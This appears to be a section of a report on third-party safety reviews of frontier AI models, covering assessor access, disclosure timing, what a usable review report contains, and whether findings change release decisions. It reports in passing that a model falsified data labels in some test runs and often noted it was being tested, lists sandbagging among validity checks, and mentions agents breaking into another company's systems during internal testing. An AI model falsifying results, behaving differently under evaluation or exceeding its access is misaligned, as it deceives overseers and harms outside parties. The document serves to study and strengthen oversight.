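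Critics objected mainly to the assessors' limited access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which an employee with a serious complaint may not want. In their GovAI paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues value such conversations partly because talking to employees makes it harder for a developer to withhold important information.

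OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. It also said there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, which is only partly right. The AI Evaluator Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier, and its general standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, is even older. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 when it reports its working conditions.

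The dispute continued into December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If so, the assignment was much narrower than the one Apollo announced, which also covered evaluations and internal use.

OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion about the programme as a whole, though he welcomes the programme and thinks it may satisfy OpenAI's separate commitments under the White House accord. The assessors' right to report what OpenAI refused improves on a contract that made its own terms confidential. Readers can use that information to discount a conclusion that rests on incomplete evidence, but it can't replace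 the missing evidence. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's planned approach will create meaningful oversight.

### The case for secrecy and time to repair

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings secret. METR thinks it is valuable for companies to share technical details with reviewers in confidence, and very reasonable for companies to check reports for accidental leaks. Without confidentiality, companies would probably share less, and reviewers would have weaker evidence for their conclusions.

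Publishing a flaw before the developer has fixed it can also help attackers. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* distinguishes security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, from behavioural flaws, such as flattering or manipulating users. For security vulnerabilities in public systems, Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. For behavioural flaws, it decides case by case, because a quick fix may not exist and publicity may help people choose safer products.

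Transluce may also keep back some of its test attacks to check whether a repair works on examples the developer hasn't seen. It withholds details that would mainly help malicious users, especially for open-weight models that nobody can patch. But a confidentiality agreement with a developer can override the policy, including the 60-day limit.

A fixed waiting period could let a developer release a model with a serious flaw that customers don't know about. If a reviewer has agreed to stay silent for 60 days after reporting a flaw, and reports one two weeks before launch, customers could use the model for more than six weeks before learning of it. The contract should therefore let the reviewer announce at launch that a serious flaw remains, without explaining how to exploit it.

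Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the developer a narrow right to remove sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether the missing material affects the conclusions. This seems better than requiring the developer's approval of the whole report, because the developer can protect a secret without being able to suppress an embarrassing result.

### What a usable report contains

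Public reports on outside reviews vary widely in quality. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. Developers decide how much of an outside evaluator's findings to include. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that surveys developers' safety practices, that it reports assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

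A report that someone else can use for a release decision should cover these points:

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Claim | The developer's exact words, and the framework version they refer to |
| System | The model version, its tools and its safeguard configuration |
| Tasks | What the testers tried, who chose the tasks, and how these relate to the threat model |
| Budget | Tokens, attempts, hours and money, compared with what the attacker in the claim could afford |
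| Elicitation | The harness, any extra training, and the testers' skill and inside information |
| Validity checks | Refusals, cheating, broken tasks, sandbagging and evaluation awareness |
| Access limits | What the reviewer requested, what the developer refused, and how this affects the conclusion |
| Redactions | What kind of material is missing, and whether it matters to the conclusion |
| Disagreements | Where reviewers differed from each other or from the developer |
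| Expiry | The date or changes after which nobody should rely on the finding |

The reviewer's report should disclose who paid for the review and who had a right to approve the report. If a task or safeguard is too sensitive to describe in public, the reviewer can put the details in a confidential annex for the people making the release decision.

Apollo reached a suitably limited conclusion in its review of GPT-6 Astra. *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo's summary of its research, reports that the model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also mentioned being tested in 41–51% of samples, and Apollo had only three days with a near-final version. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, though a developer could have presented them as a 200-fold improvement. For Claude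 Opus 4.6, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment. Declining is more honest than giving a vague endorsement, as long as the reviewer explains why.

Most claims about misuse need the same treatment. Suppose a reviewer writes, "We tested the model before release and found no serious problems." In this invented case, the developer had claimed that its safeguards would stop a novice with three months to spare from getting useful help with attacks on hospital software. A properly limited version might read:

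> Four experienced testers each spent 40 hours trying to get the 2 March version of the model to help attack practice copies of hospital software, with the public refusal training and filters on. The developer's claim covers a novice with about 130 hours. The testers found no universal jailbreak, but they got useful help on 3 of 40 tasks. The original attacks stopped working after the developer changed its filters, but the testers had no time to look for new ones. The results cover only the refusals and filters, because the developer exempted the testers from account bans and refused to share its monitoring logs. Nobody tested the model without safeguards, so the results don't show that it lacks the ability. The developer removed one paragraph about how a filter works, which does not affect the conclusion. One tester believes the three successes reveal a wider weakness; the other three disagree.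 The evidence does not yet support the developer's claim. This finding expires on 30 June, or sooner if the developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards.

Both versions describe the same test, but the first would probably reassure a board of directors, while the second gives it a reason to ask for another round of red-teaming. The reviewer who wrote the first version may have thought the three successes no longer counted because the developer had repaired them. A required section on repairs and retesting would have exposed this easy mistake.

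### Whether findings change releases

A well-written report achieves little if nobody acts on it. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits in general depend on both rigorous tests and good integration into decision-making.

The largest study of what companies do with outside findings is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about a particular model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. They then looked for public evidence that companies had responded.

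Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented and explicitly linked to the finding. A response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

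Companies may have acted on some of the findings counted in the 86% figure, either by fixing a problem without announcing it or by announcing the repair without crediting the evaluator. The researchers also had to judge which responses were proportionate, and they included evaluations of all kinds, not only pre-release reviews. The study is strong evidence that outsiders usually can't confirm whether a company acted, but much weaker evidence about how often companies act. Developers could easily improve the public record by listing each serious finding and what they did about it.

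Outside review has clearly changed some decisions, although neither of the two reviews described here stopped a release. OpenAI changed its adversarial fine-tuning test of gpt-oss on assessors' recommendations, but this did not change the product. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra had a more direct effect, because OpenAI supplied an improved model a week after SecureBio reported the weak refusals.

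Some critics think evaluations can do harm even when they find real problems. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that they shift the burden of proof from AI companies to evaluators, who must prove danger. It holds that companies should instead have to justify going ahead, because experts disagree so much about how to make advanced AI safe. The objection is strong against a process in which a developer may release any model unless a reviewer finds something wrong in a few days. It is weaker when the developer has to present a safety case first and an inconclusive review counts against that case. Reviewers can help by reporting "not established" as a separate result from "safe".

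### Who decides, and how concerns reach them

In a voluntary review, the developer decides whether to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes risk assessment as the work of internal teams, with outside assessments complementing and supporting that work. Even the mandatory audits in Illinois don't let the auditor veto a release.

Giving every reviewer a veto could let a team block a release after testing only one kind of risk. A team that spent two weeks on cyber tests can judge whether the evidence supports a cyber claim, but may know little about biology, security against theft or the model's benefits. The LessWrong post on third-party risk assessment argues that producing facts and analysing the overall risk take different skills. It would be sensible for each reviewer to decide whether the evidence supports a particular claim, and for a named executive to decide whether to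 release the model and give written reasons for rejecting any reviewer's conclusion.

Reviewers also need a way to bypass that executive, who may be under pressure to meet a launch date. In Transluce's pilot, disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions go first to a contact at OpenAI, and then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar route for serious findings, but theirs makes a senior employee formally responsible for the response and would eventually add a government body.

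Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it will adopt, and then report its progress. The board also needs to hear about concerns before launch. If it hears about one a week later, attackers may already have used the flaw, and if the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw them. The contract should therefore require the developer to answer every serious concern before launch, and let the reviewer say publicly that it raised one.

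The people deciding have more choices than releasing the model as planned or cancelling it:

| What the review found | Possible decision | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A specific flaw in a safeguard | Delay the release, repair the flaw and test again | Whether new attacks succeed, not only the original one |
| One tool or feature creates most of the risk | Release the model without it | Whether users can get the same result another way |
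| The safeguards are too weak for the public but good enough for vetted users | Restrict the capability to an access tier | Whether the vetting and monitoring work |
| The risk is acceptable only while the developer can monitor use | Offer the model as an online service and keep the weights private | Whether the weights are secure against theft |
| The evidence is inconclusive | Extend the review, or start with a small group of users for a fixed period | What result would justify a wider release |
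| The safety claim is false and no repair works | Withhold the model | Whether staff and internal AI agents will continue to use it |

A delay is usually the easiest of these decisions to reverse, so it is a reasonable default when a serious question remains open. Delay also has drawbacks, such as keeping the model from defenders who could have used it, and a developer may fear that a less careful competitor will release first. Setting the conditions for a delay before testing begins makes them harder to dismiss in the week of the launch.

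Withholding a model from the public doesn't remove every risk, because the company may still use it for its own research. For example, agents broke into another company's systems during OpenAI's internal testing. If a review leads a developer to cancel a launch, the reviewer should ask what the model will still have access to inside the company and who will check that access.
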